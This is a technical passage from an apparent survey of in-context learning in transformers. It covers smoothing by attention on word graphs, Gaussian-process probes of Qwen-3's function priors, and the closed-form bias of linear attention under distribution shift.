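Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, derive the grid in two steps from how attention changes the vectors. The first step shows that a word's vector depends less on its context later in the prompt. The vectors for two occurrences of "apple" differ at first because different words came before them. As the walk gets longer, averages over earlier positions stabilize, and the vector for a word $x$ at position $k$ comes within $\gamma/\sqrt k$ of a fixed vector $z_x$ that depends only on $x$.

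The second step runs across the layers. Each attention layer replaces $z_x$ with

$$z'_x=\rho_A\,z_x+\rho_B\sum_y\frac{w_{xy}}{d_x}\,z_y+c.$$

Here $\rho_A$ is the share of attention that goes to occurrences of the same word, and $\rho_B$ is the share that goes to its neighbours on the graph. The fractions $w_{xy}/d_x$ weight the average over neighbours towards those the walk visits more often. The remaining attention goes to the first token or is spread evenly over all words. It adds the same vector $c$ to every word, so it doesn't change their relative positions.

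Take a ring of eight words, and look at one coordinate of their vectors, so that each word has a single number. Suppose each layer replaces a word's number with the average of itself and its two neighbours. If the numbers form a wave with $k$ full cycles around the ring, word $j$ has the number $\cos(2\pi kj/8)$, and its two neighbours add up to $2\cos(2\pi k/8)$ times that number. The layer therefore keeps the shape of the wave and multiplies its size by

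$$\frac{1+2\cos(2\pi k/8)}{3}.$$

| Cycles around the ring | Factor per layer | Size left after four layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all words equal) | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.805 | 42% |
| 2 | 0.333 | 1.2% |
| 3 | −0.138 | 0.04% |
| 4 (alternating signs) | −0.333 | 1.2% |

Any assignment of numbers to the words is a sum of these waves. After four layers, almost all the remaining variation is in the one-cycle wave. This wave has two versions, a sine and a cosine, and plotting one against the other puts the eight words on a circle in the right order. The constant pattern doesn't appear in the plot because principal component analysis first subtracts the mean.

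The alternating pattern shrinks here only if each word also attends to itself. If each layer averaged only the word's two neighbours, the pattern would change sign at every layer and never shrink.

Other graphs have their own slow and fast patterns, the eigenvectors of a matrix built from their connections. Under their assumptions, Yang and colleagues prove that

$$\lim_{L\to\infty}\,\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{\lVert\text{fast patterns}\rVert}{\lVert\text{slow patterns}\rVert}=0,$$

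where $n$ is the length of the prompt and $L$ the number of layers. The layers may include feed-forward networks, provided these don't amplify the fast patterns by more than the averaging damps them.

This also explains why the energy falls but doesn't reach zero. The fast patterns fade while the slow ones persist or grow. In Llama-3.1-8B, the total energy decreased across layers, but the energy in the slowest patterns increased. The theory also explains why the grid looks squashed at its edges in the plots. The walk visits the edges less often, so the model averages over a reweighted version of the grid.

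### How far the theorem applies to real models

The theorem shows what happens if a model attends to repeated words and their neighbours, but doesn't explain why training would produce such attention. To check whether a trained model attends this way, Yang and colleagues measured attention in Llama-3.1-8B and found that over 70% of it went to the same word, its neighbours or the first token.

The 70% figure doesn't establish how much smoothing the model does. Language models often put much of their attention on the first token, and that attention does no averaging over neighbours. Some of the 70% could also be due to chance, since attention spread evenly over a long walk on a 4×4 grid would put about 28% of its weight on the current word and its neighbours.

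The main version of the theorem also leaves out residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output and slow the damping. In the ring example without them, four layers reduce the two-cycle wave to 3% of its original size relative to the one-cycle wave. With them, it is still at 30% after four layers and takes 12 layers to reach 3%. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so residual connections make the theorem less precise about real models but don't rule it out.

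Yang and colleagues also tested the prediction that the model should be robust to noise. They made the walk jump to a random word at 1% of its steps. The model at first predicted some of these false transitions but eventually predicted only real neighbours. However, a model that simply counted transitions and predicted the most frequent successor would also ignore the jumps, without any smoothing. In a walk of 1,400 words on a 4×4 grid, each real transition occurs about 29 times, while there are only about 14 random jumps in total.

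### Whether predictions depend on the smooth representations

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, ICLR Blogposts 2026) argues that the grid in the representations is a side effect, not how the model finds the next word. An induction head can solve the task because every word it recalls is a neighbour of the current word. When Arditi disabled the 32 strongest induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from about 90% to 40%, but the grid remained visible. Disabling 32 heads that attend to the previous token reduced accuracy to about 30% and destroyed the grid. Disabling 32 random heads left accuracy at around 85%.

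The previous-token heads mix each word's vector with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour on the grid. Arditi imitated this by giving the 16 words random vectors and adding to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. One such step was enough to make the grid appear. This imitation doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to appear in the language model, whose previous-token heads are active from the start. Averaging over a long prompt, as in the first step of the theorem, may explain the delay.

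The ring gives another reason to doubt that slow patterns alone produce the predictions. The correct next-word distribution gives each neighbour a probability of 0.5 and the current word zero. If you break this distribution into waves and keep only the constant and one-cycle parts, the current word gets 0.30 and each neighbour 0.25, so the most likely prediction is the current word, which can't come next. To predict correctly, the model also needs the fast patterns or a separate mechanism such as an induction head.

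Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, think the model uses both mechanisms. They mixed walks on a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words, and found the two structures in separate directions of the representation space. They then copied the model's activation from the end of a grid prompt to the end of a ring prompt. In late layers, this moved the predictions almost entirely to the grid neighbours, including neighbours that had never followed the current word in the ring prompt. But those words could have followed it in the grid prompt. By a late layer, the copied activation may already contain the successors that induction heads have recalled, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two accounts.

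*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports a result that is harder to explain by copying. The model read words generated by a walk on a hidden 4×4 grid in which each place produces one of four words at random. The researchers kept some pairs of words from occurring in sequence, but the model could still predict these transitions from the layout of the grid. Smoothing might help because words from the same place have the same neighbours, so averaging makes their vectors more alike. An attention head that matches similar vectors could then retrieve what followed a different word from the same place.

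Even when models represent the graph well, they often can't use that representation for anything else. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models from the Gemma and OLMo families. The models reliably continued a walk that was already part of their own reply. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to reply with the next word, although they represented the graph just as well.

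Lepori and colleagues then added examples of a rule, such as moving two places down the grid, and asked the models to apply it to a new word. Accuracy reached only about 40% on the 4×4 grid. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two reasoning models from 2025, had some success when the words lay on a line but failed on grids. A smooth representation is therefore poor evidence that the predictions a model makes from it will be smooth or even sensible.

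### Frequencies in the training data

For ordinary numerical functions, the training distribution can determine whether a transformer prefers low frequencies. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, trained transformers on functions of the form

$$f(x)=a_0+\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(a_n\cos\frac{n\pi x}{L}+b_n\sin\frac{n\pi x}{L}\Big),$$

with $x$ between $-L$ and $L$ and frequencies up to $N=10$. To find out what function a model had inferred from a prompt, they asked for its predictions at many inputs and computed how strongly each frequency was present in them.

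One model was trained on functions that all included the ten frequencies, with coefficients drawn from the same normal distribution. After two examples, its predictions contained all the frequencies about equally. After 21 examples from a function whose highest frequency was 4, the frequencies above 4 had almost disappeared from its predictions. There are 21 unknown coefficients, so 21 examples are generally enough to determine the function.

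Panwar and colleagues trained a second model on an equal mix of ten function classes, with maximum frequencies of 1, 2 and so on up to 10. Every training function could therefore include frequency 1, but only a tenth could include frequency 10. This model was strongly biased toward low frequencies when prompts were short, but again recovered the right frequencies when prompts were long. The bias reversed when high frequencies were made more common in training.

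The ridge formula shows how a prior can have this effect when the labels are noisy. Suppose the coefficients of frequency $n$ have prior variance $s_n^2$, the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and the prompt has $m$ examples at evenly spaced inputs. The Bayes predictor then keeps, on average, a fraction

$$\frac{s_n^2}{s_n^2+2\sigma^2/m}$$

of each true coefficient. With noise variance 1 and 20 examples, a frequency with prior variance 1 keeps 91% of its size, while one with prior variance 0.1 keeps only 50%. After 200 examples, they keep 99% and 91%. So a preference for slow waves is a form of shrinkage that acts more strongly on the fast ones.

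Panwar and colleagues conclude that transformers add no inductive bias of their own. Their results support this for these frequencies and well-trained networks, but are less informative about networks that approximate the Bayes predictor poorly, or about frequencies that never occurred in training.

### Measuring smoothness with Gaussian processes

For a language model, researchers have to infer the prior over functions from its predictions. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, did this with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Its kernel is the function that gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. For inputs at distance $\delta$, the paper uses the kernels

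$$k_{\text{rough}}=\sigma_f^2\,e^{-\delta/\ell},\qquad k_{\text{smooth}}=\sigma_f^2\,e^{-\delta^2/(2\ell)}.$$

The first is the Matérn-½ kernel and the second is the squared exponential. The output variance $\sigma_f^2$ sets how far the functions typically are from zero, and the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the correlation between their values falls as the inputs move apart. The kernels differ most at short distances. If you move two inputs ten times closer together, the typical difference between their values becomes about ten times smaller under the squared exponential kernel, but only about three times smaller under the Matérn-½ kernel. Functions from the Matérn-½ kernel are therefore jagged at every scale.

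Given examples with labels $y$, the prediction for a query is

$$\mu=k_*^\top\,(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,y,$$

where $K$ contains the covariances between the examples, $k_*$ those between the query and the examples, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. With a single example labelled 1 and almost no noise, the smooth kernel with $\ell=8$ predicts 0.37 for a query at distance 4. With $\ell=1$ it predicts 0.0003. A shorter length scale makes the prediction return to the average much sooner.

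Akata and colleagues drew 200 functions from each of four processes (rough or smooth, with a length scale of 1 or 8) for each input dimension from one to four. They gave Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters up to 49 noisy examples as plain text and asked for the label of a new input. The models' errors were generally close to those of a Gaussian process given the correct kernel, and well below those from copying the label of the nearest example.

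To infer the models' prior, they computed the mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ that each kernel gave for a query, and scored the model's prediction $\hat y$ by its log-likelihood:

$$-\tfrac12\log(2\pi v)-\frac{(\hat y-\mu)^2}{2v}.$$

On functions of one input, the rough kernel scored best for every model size, whether the functions in the prompt were rough or smooth. Llama and Gemma models showed the same pattern. This would be surprising if it reflected the models' real biases, since people tend to expect smooth functions.

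### A confound in the measurement

The rough kernel has an advantage unrelated to the model. Its predictions between examples are less certain, so it has a larger variance $v$ and penalises misses less. Suppose the smooth kernel's prediction has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the rough kernel's has 0.2. If the model's answer is 0.2 from the smooth kernel's mean and 0.3 from the rough kernel's, it scores −5.9 under the smooth kernel and −0.4 under the rough one, even though it is closer to the smooth prediction.

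Akata and colleagues found this problem themselves when they replaced the language model with Gaussian processes. Even the predictions of a smooth process scored much better under the rough kernel, so the original test can't identify a smooth predictor.

The larger variance can't be the only reason, though. If a smooth process predicts its own mean and is scored against itself, the error is zero, and its smaller variance gives it the higher score. It can score lower only if the scoring process has different settings. One possible cause is the output variance, which the paper lists as 0.001 for the functions in the prompts but 1 for the scoring processes.

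Their correction adds the same extra variance $\tau^2$ to every kernel's prediction, with $\tau^2$ fitted to all the misses together. In the example above, $\tau^2=0.04$ changes the scores to 0.19 for the smooth kernel and −0.22 for the rough one, so the closer prediction now scores better. After this correction, smoother kernels often fitted the Qwen-3 predictions better, depending on the functions in the prompt. Among smooth kernels, those with a short length scale $\ell$ still fitted best. The models therefore seem to expect functions that change over short distances, but not necessarily jagged ones.

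For functions of three or four inputs, the smooth kernel scored best even without the correction, and Akata and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models favor more regular functions in higher dimensions. The evidence is weak, because in four dimensions 49 examples lie so far apart that they provide little information about the query. The 14-billion-parameter model's average score was −0.74 per prediction under the smooth kernel and −0.88 under the rough one. A scoring process that ignored the examples would give −0.92 to a prediction of zero, so the examples had little effect on the score under either kernel.

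### How fine-tuning changed the predictions

Akata and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on one-dimensional functions from the smooth kernel with $\ell=8$, which had scored worst. They changed only a small set of added weights and compared two methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the correct labels. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, has the model generate several answers and reinforces those with smaller errors than the rest. The table gives the average uncorrected scores of the 8-billion-parameter model under that same smooth kernel, before and after 2,000 training steps:

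| Functions in the prompt | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| Rough | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with GRPO both moved predictions for smooth functions towards the smooth kernel. For rough functions, GRPO also moved predictions towards the smooth kernel, but supervised fine-tuning moved them away from it. Akata and colleagues read this as a sign that reinforcement learning generalises better, while supervised fine-tuning overfits to the training functions.

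However, these scores mix accuracy with smoothness. An average of −6,390 means that the typical error was about 113 of the kernel's standard deviations. When errors are that large, any reduction in them raises the score a great deal, even if the predictions become no smoother. Both methods did reduce the models' errors on new functions. Most clearly, fine-tuning made the models better at predicting the functions they trained on, as the Fourier experiments would also suggest.

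### Whether the results conflict

Yang and colleagues suspect that the low-frequency bias is universal in trained transformers when a Markov process generates the data. Qwen-3's short length scales do not necessarily contradict a general preference for smoothness, because the two findings concern different kinds of smoothness. On the word graph, smoothness means that words which often follow one another have similar vectors, while in the numerical task it means that nearby inputs have similar predicted labels.

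The theorem does not apply to the numerical task, because it requires a small set of words that recur many times, with each word next to its graph neighbours in the prompt. Akata and colleagues drew their inputs at random from 0 to 29, so an input of 12.1 was as likely to follow 27.4 as 12.3, and averaging each example with the previous one would not smooth anything along the number line. Even in the graph task, the correct output contains fast patterns that the averaging removes.

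The Fourier experiments are the closer comparison because they also measure numerical predictions. In those experiments, models had no fixed preference for low or high frequencies; their preference depended on the training distribution. Training on many irregular series of numbers could explain a language model's preference for short length scales, although Akata and colleagues can't tell whether the preference comes from the training data or from attention. If a new prompt has widely spaced examples, the predictions of a model with this preference should move back towards an average between the examples, whereas a smoother predictor would continue the trend.

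## The exact bias of linear attention

Researchers could only infer Qwen-3's biases from its predictions. For a much smaller transformer with a single layer of linear attention (attention without the softmax), they can derive a formula for the trained predictor, which gives its bias exactly.

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2024), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, worked out what the model learns from linear regression without noise. They write the prompt as a matrix with one column per example and a last column for the query $x$, where a zero stands in for the missing label:

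$$E=\begin{pmatrix}x_1&\cdots&x_N&x\\ y_1&\cdots&y_N&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The layer computes

$$E+\frac1N\,W_V\,E\,E^\top W_K\,E,$$

and the number in the bottom right corner is the prediction. Training adjusts $W_V$, which combines the usual value and output matrices, and $W_K$, which combines the key and query matrices.

The training prompts are those of the regression testbed, with $N$ examples each, except that the inputs have a covariance matrix $\Lambda$. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett prove that with unlimited training prompts and suitable starting weights, gradient descent in very small steps reaches the lowest loss possible for this model. Given $n$ examples, the trained model then predicts

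$$\hat y=x^\top\,\Gamma^{-1}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i x_i\Big),\qquad \Gamma=\Big(1+\frac1N\Big)\Lambda+\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}\,I,$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of the input variances. The examples affect only the average of label times input. The matrix $\Gamma$ stays as training left it.

Least squares has almost the same form:

$$\hat y_{\text{LS}}=x^\top\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i x_i^\top\Big)^{-1}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i x_i\Big).$$

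Least squares measures how the inputs vary in the prompt, while linear attention relies on how they varied in training.

A case with one input of variance 1 shows why $\Gamma$ isn't simply $\Lambda$. Since $y_i=wx_i$, the average of label times input is $wm$, where $m$ is the average of the squared inputs. The model can only multiply this by a constant $a$, so its estimate of the slope is $amw$. The constant that minimises the expected value of $(am-1)^2$ is

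$$a=\frac{\mathbb E[m]}{\mathbb E[m^2]}=\frac{1}{1+2/N}.$$

$m$ is 1 on average but fluctuates from prompt to prompt, and a multiplier slightly below 1 reduces the resulting error. With $d$ inputs, the products of different inputs don't cancel exactly in a finite prompt, so they add to the fluctuations and the 2 in the formula becomes $d+1$.

The trained formula also describes one step of gradient descent. At a slope of zero, the gradient of half the mean squared error is minus the average of $y_ix_i$, so one step from there with the matrix $\Gamma^{-1}$ as the step size gives the same prediction. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) found that trained layers of linear attention behave like such a step. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proved that one step is the best such a layer can do when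 the inputs are standard normal, even if the labels contain noise. The layer takes only the first of the many steps that gradient descent would need to reach the least-squares answer.

### Shrinkage that more examples don't remove

If the inputs are independent with variance 1, $\Gamma$ is the identity matrix times $1+(d+1)/N$. For a fixed task, the average of $y_ix_i$ equals $w$ in expectation, so the average prediction is

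$$\mathbb E[\hat y]=\frac{w\cdot x}{1+(d+1)/N}.$$

With 20 inputs and 40 examples per training prompt, the denominator is 1.525, and the model multiplies every slope by 0.66 on average. The formula doesn't depend on $n$, the number of examples in the test prompt. Adding examples makes the model's predictions less variable, but they settle on 66% of the right answer.

Only longer training prompts reduce this bias. The table gives the squared error for 20 inputs as a share of the error from always answering zero:

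| Examples per training prompt | Slope multiplied by | Error with equally long test prompts | Error with unlimited test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.66 | 34% | 12% |
| 100 | 0.83 | 17% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 2.1% | 0.04% |

Ridge regression also shrinks its estimates, but its shrinkage comes from noise in the labels and fades as examples accumulate. Here the labels contain no noise and the Bayes predictor is exactly right after 20 examples, so all of the model's remaining error is Bayes gap. More training can't reduce it, because the model has already reached the lowest loss it can.

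When the inputs have different variances, the shrinkage is uneven. The model multiplies the slope of an input with variance $v$ by

$$\frac{v}{(1+1/N)\,v+\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)/N}.$$

Suppose half of the 20 inputs have variance 1.9 and the other half 0.1, again with 40 examples per training prompt. The model shrinks the slopes of the first half to 78% of their true size and those of the second half to 17%. This adds little error in training, because the second half hardly affects the labels. But if the query has a large value for one of those inputs, the prediction can be far too close to zero. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett describe the model as robust to unusual queries, which is true when the training prompts are long enough to make this shrinkage negligible.

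### Larger inputs and new tasks

Now double all the test inputs, which makes their variance four times larger. The labels double as well, so the average of label times input is four times larger, while $\Gamma$ stays the same. In the example with 20 inputs and 40 training examples, the model now multiplies the slope by

$$\frac{4}{1.525}\approx2.6.$$

The predictions are about 2.6 times too large, and always predicting zero would give a smaller squared error. Least squares would still be exact, because the larger inputs also enter the matrix it inverts.

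A small increase in input variance reduces the bias. At 1.525 times the training variance, the overshoot exactly cancels the shrinkage, and the model is unbiased. If the inputs are half their usual size, both errors lower the slope, which falls to 16% of its true value.

*Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) studies one possible correction, a temperature that divides the whole prediction by a constant in the paper's linear model. Dividing by 2.6 would remove the bias in this example. However, choosing the constant requires knowing how the inputs have shifted, and one constant can't correct a shift that spreads the inputs out in some directions and compresses them in others.

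It would seem natural to train on inputs of many different variances instead. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett show that this doesn't work for a single layer of linear attention. They drew the variance $v$ of each input afresh for every prompt, from an exponential distribution with mean 1. For very long prompts, the best multiplier is

$$\frac{\mathbb E[v^2]}{\mathbb E[v^3]}=\frac{2}{6}=\frac13,$$

so the model multiplies the true slope by $v/3$. It is right only when the variance happens to be 3, and on average it predicts a third of the correct value. Prompts with a high variance produce the largest errors, so training chooses a multiplier that avoids overshooting on them. The model still has one fixed matrix and can't adapt it to the prompt.

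Task shift does much less harm. If $w$ becomes ten times longer, the average of label times input grows tenfold, and so do the prediction and the correct answer. The relative error stays the same because $\Gamma$ does not depend on the task in the prompt. New noise in the labels averages out over a long prompt.

The labels don't have to follow a straight line. With one standard normal input and labels $y=x^3$, the average of label times input tends to 3, the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin. The model's predictions follow that line, apart from the usual shrinkage. With $y=x^2$, the average tends to zero, so the model predicts zero for every query.

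Mahankali and colleagues prove that the best linear attention layer still takes one least-squares step when the training labels come from a broad family of non-linear functions. *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (2026) quantifies the resulting error in high dimensions. The layer learns the linear part of such a task and the rest acts as additional noise, so some error remains even with unlimited data.

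### Limited training data in high dimensions

The formula for $\Gamma$ assumes unlimited training prompts, each with a new task. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, calculated the error of a slightly more general linear attention model when both are limited and $d$ is large. With $K$ distinct tasks and $m$ training prompts, they let everything grow together while holding three ratios constant:

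$$\frac{N}{d},\qquad\frac{K}{d},\qquad\frac{m}{d^2}.$$

A task has $d$ unknown slopes, so it takes about $d$ examples to estimate them. It also takes about $d$ tasks to find the directions in which tasks vary. The trained matrix has about $d^2$ entries, so it takes about $d^2$ prompts to determine them. Doubling $d$ therefore doubles the examples and tasks needed but quadruples the training prompts.

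More training prompts don't always help. When prompts are very long and tasks very diverse, the error depends only on $\tau=m/d^2$ and the noise variance $\rho$, in units where the labels have variance 1 before noise:

$$\text{error}=\begin{cases}1-\tau+\dfrac{\rho}{1-\tau}&\text{if }\tau<1,\\[2ex]\dfrac{\rho\,\tau}{\tau-1}&\text{if }\tau>1.\end{cases}$$

With 100 inputs and a noise variance of 0.01, the error is 0.52 after 5,000 training prompts, 1.01 after 9,900 and 0.02 after 20,000. At 9,900, the model does no better than always answering zero. Near 10,000 prompts, the matrix has just enough entries to fit every training label exactly, including the noise, and doing so requires extreme values. Statisticians call this pattern double descent. A penalty on large weights flattens the peak in error.

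That peak comes from fitting noise, but a shortage of tasks produces a systematic preference for the training tasks. Without noise, and with long prompts and plenty of training data, the error on new tasks exceeds the error on training tasks by

$$1-\frac Kd\quad\text{if }K<d,$$

and by nothing if $K$ is larger than $d$. With 50 tasks and 100 inputs, the difference is half the variance of the labels. This has a geometric explanation. Fifty task vectors span only 50 of the 100 directions, and on average half of a new task's squared length lies in the others. The model has never had to predict anything from those directions.

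The transition at $K=d$ requires far fewer tasks than the threshold found by Raventós and colleagues, who needed thousands of tasks with eight inputs. The linear model has much less to memorise, because a single matrix can record which directions tasks vary in but can't store a list of thousands of separate tasks.

With fewer tasks than inputs, enough training prompts, and no penalty on large weights, the error on new tasks also grows without limit as prompts get longer. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the missing penalty, so the result doesn't imply that long prompts are harmful in general.

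Parts of their derivation are heuristic, but simulations match the results closely. They also trained transformers with softmax attention on 20, 40 and 80 inputs. The number of prompts at the peak grew as $d^{1.66}$ for softmax attention alone, and as $d^{2.13}$ and $d^{2.08}$ for networks with two and three blocks of attention and feed-forward layers. Near $K=d$, the two-block network also stopped favouring its training tasks. But these networks trained for thousands of passes over the same prompts, so the peak is less relevant to networks that get a new prompt at every step, as in most of the regression experiments.

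### When the average task isn't zero

So far the average task has been zero, which is also the value linear attention shrinks towards. But real tasks usually have something in common. For example, if house prices rise with floor area in every city, a predictor should start from a positive slope and use the examples to adjust it.

With one input of variance 1, prompts of 10 examples, and slopes with a mean of 10 and a variance of 1, the best multiplier is still $1/(1+2/10)=0.83$. For a city with a slope of 11, linear attention predicts a slope of 9.2 on average, which is further from 11 than the mean slope of 10 that it could have learned in training. Its expected squared error over all cities is 16.8. A predictor that starts at 10 and applies the same multiplier only to the difference from 10 predicts 10.8 on average for the same city, and its expected squared error over all cities is 0.17.

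Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024), in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, prove that this happens in any dimension. If the average task is $w_0$, the inputs have variance 1 and prompts have $N$ examples, the lowest error of linear attention exceeds that of the same model with an added linear feed-forward layer by at least

$$\frac{2}{3(N+1)}\,\lVert w_0\rVert^2.$$

The feed-forward layer helps because it can store $w_0$. The best version of the larger model predicts

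$$\hat y=x^\top\Big[w_0+A\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-w_0\cdot x_i)\,x_i\Big],$$

where $A$ is another matrix learned in training. This is a step of gradient descent that starts from the average task, and its error doesn't depend on how far that task is from zero. With enough noise in the labels, it comes within a constant factor of the Bayes predictor's error.

Softmax networks showed the same problem. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett trained six-layer GPT-2 models with 20 inputs and 40 examples. When the average task was zero, the loss was 0.003 with feed-forward layers and 0.024 without them. When all 20 average slopes were 10, the loss was 0.013 with feed-forward layers and 8.871 without them. Five extra layers of attention did not make up for the missing feed-forward layers.

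A smaller change can also repair linear attention. In *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*, Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) replaced the zero in the last column of the prompt matrix with an initial guess, $w_0\cdot x$, and let the model learn $w_0$ in training. The attention layer then adds its correction to this guess. With 10 inputs and 10 examples, the repaired model matched a gradient step from the average task. Adding attention heads instead reduced the error, but heads beyond the eleventh made almost no difference, and the remaining gap grew in proportion to $\lVert w_0\rVert^2$.

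In a workshop poster, Xie, Yuan and colleagues call the result of a wrong initial guess a constant bias, in the sense that training can't remove it at a given prompt length. It does shrink as training and test prompts both get longer, at a rate of $1/N$ according to Zhang, Wu and Bartlett. Xie, Yuan and colleagues also state a theorem that, for infinitely long prompts and a non-zero average task, the gradient of the loss is not zero for any weights. This is hard to accept as stated, because with unlimited noise-free examples and inputs of variance 1, the average of label times input is exactly $w$. Ordinary linear attention can therefore predict perfectly, and at zero loss the gradient is zero.

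They also tried initial guesses on two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models scored how similar two sentences were, given 10 scored pairs as examples, and their errors fell when the prompt included guesses from a small separate model. This is weak evidence that language models share the bias, because the guesses contained information about the answers, which would help almost any predictor.

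### Full transformers on shifted prompts

The constant shrinkage doesn't carry over to deep transformers. With 20 inputs and 40 examples, the error of linear attention is 34% of the error from always answering zero, whereas the GPT-2 model of Zhang, Wu and Bartlett reached a loss of 0.003 in the same setting. Several layers can take several steps, and softmax attention and feed-forward layers allow other procedures.

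The sensitivity to the scale of the inputs carries over at least partly to GPT-2 models. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett trained these models with 20 inputs of variance 1 and tested them on prompts in which each input had its own random variance. The models performed adequately when the variances averaged 1 but failed when they averaged 4 or 9. Training on random variances helped more than it does in linear attention, though the models were still less accurate than least squares at an average of 9. Their errors also rose sharply when a test prompt was longer than the training prompts. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett suspect this is because the model's position markers are still random for positions that never occurred in training.

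Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, tested a more drastic shift. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer on prompts of 40 noise-free examples with 20 inputs, with the input vectors restricted to a random 10-dimensional subspace. It predicted well on new prompts from that subspace, but badly on prompts from the orthogonal 10-dimensional subspace or from the whole space. When they blended inputs from the two subspaces, the error rose gradually with the orthogonal share. Running least squares on only the part of each input inside the training subspace gave different errors, so the transformer wasn't just doing that.

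The theory of linear attention predicts that if the inputs never vary in some direction during training, the corresponding entries of the trained matrix receive zero gradient and keep their random starting values. Predictions that depend on that direction are then arbitrary.

Hill and colleagues also restricted the tasks instead of the inputs, drawing every training $w$ from a 10-dimensional subspace. The transformer again failed on tasks from the other 10 directions. When they fitted a weight vector to its predictions, the part inside the training subspace averaged 0.35 in length and the part outside only 0.04. The claim that linear attention tolerates task shift assumed training tasks that vary in every direction, so this result does not contradict it. The general solution of Zhang, Wu and Bartlett also covers training tasks that vary in only some directions. With 40 examples and 10 of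 the 20 task directions missing from training, linear attention would multiply slopes by 0.78 in the familiar directions and by zero in the rest.

Hill and colleagues draw the same conclusion from both tests, but only the failure on new inputs is a Bayes gap. The Bayes predictor for the restricted tasks also rules out the new tasks, so the network's failure on them is correct given its training distribution. Goddard and colleagues' networks succeeded on tasks outside their training region, but that region was a cap of the sphere, which still contains tasks that vary in every direction.

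Rescaling the inputs gave results closer to the linear formula. Hill and colleagues multiplied all the inputs in a prompt by factors from 0.5 to 10. The error of least squares stayed flat, while the transformer's grew rapidly as the factor moved away from 1. A second transformer, trained on factors of 1, 2 and 3, was much more robust, unlike a single layer of linear attention, which can't adjust to the scale of a prompt however varied its training is.

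They also report that least squares beats the transformer by several orders of magnitude even on familiar prompts with more than 20 examples. Least squares is exact up to rounding on noise-free labels, so even a very accurate network can have an error thousands of times larger. The failures on shifted prompts are much better evidence that the transformer isn't running least squares.

Hill and colleagues examined how unfamiliar inputs affect the network internally. They collected the vectors it computes just before its final output and found the directions in which these vary most within a prompt. The two main directions were nearly the same for all prompts from the training subspace. They then defined a region that should contain 95% of such prompts. About 94% of new prompts from the training subspace fell inside it, compared with 19% from the orthogonal subspace. For a transformer trained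 on the whole space, the figures were 91% and 93%, so the gap depends on the training inputs and not on the subspace itself.

Prompts that matched the usual directions more closely had lower errors, with a correlation of −0.56 between match and error. That correlation pools familiar and unfamiliar prompts, which differ in both match and error, so it may be of little use for predicting which familiar prompts will have large errors. A poor match could still be a warning that a prompt lies outside the training distribution. Unlike the formula for linear attention, it doesn't indicate whether the prediction will be too large or too small.

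## Softmax attention and prediction beyond the examples

Linear attention can overshoot when the inputs are larger than in training. A single layer of softmax attention can have the opposite problem. If its values are the labels, its prediction for a query $x$ is

$$\hat y=\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,y_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{\exp(x_i^\top Q\,x)}{\sum_j\exp(x_j^\top Q\,x)},$$

where $Q$ combines the trained query and key matrices. The weights are positive and sum to one, so the prediction is an average of the labels in the prompt. It can't be higher than the highest label or lower than the lowest.

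The examples (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) follow $y=2x$, so the right answer for the query 10 is 20. With $Q=0.1$, the scores are 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and the layer predicts 5.15. A larger $Q$ moves the prediction towards 6, but no value of $Q$ gets it past 6. For the query −10, the right answer is −20, but the layer can't predict anything below 2. These limits would be the same if the weights also depended on each example's position in the prompt.

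Statisticians call this kind of predictor a kernel smoother: it averages the labels, weighted by how similar each input is to the query. Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Ghost in the Kernel*, write softmax attention in this form, with the exponential of the score as the measure of similarity. If all inputs have the same length and $Q$ is the identity matrix divided by $h^2$, the weights are proportional to

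$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x_i-x\rVert^2}{2h^2}\Big),$$

because the terms that distinguish this from the dot product are the same for every example and cancel. A small $h$ makes the layer rely on the nearest examples. A large $h$ averages out more noise but flattens the function.

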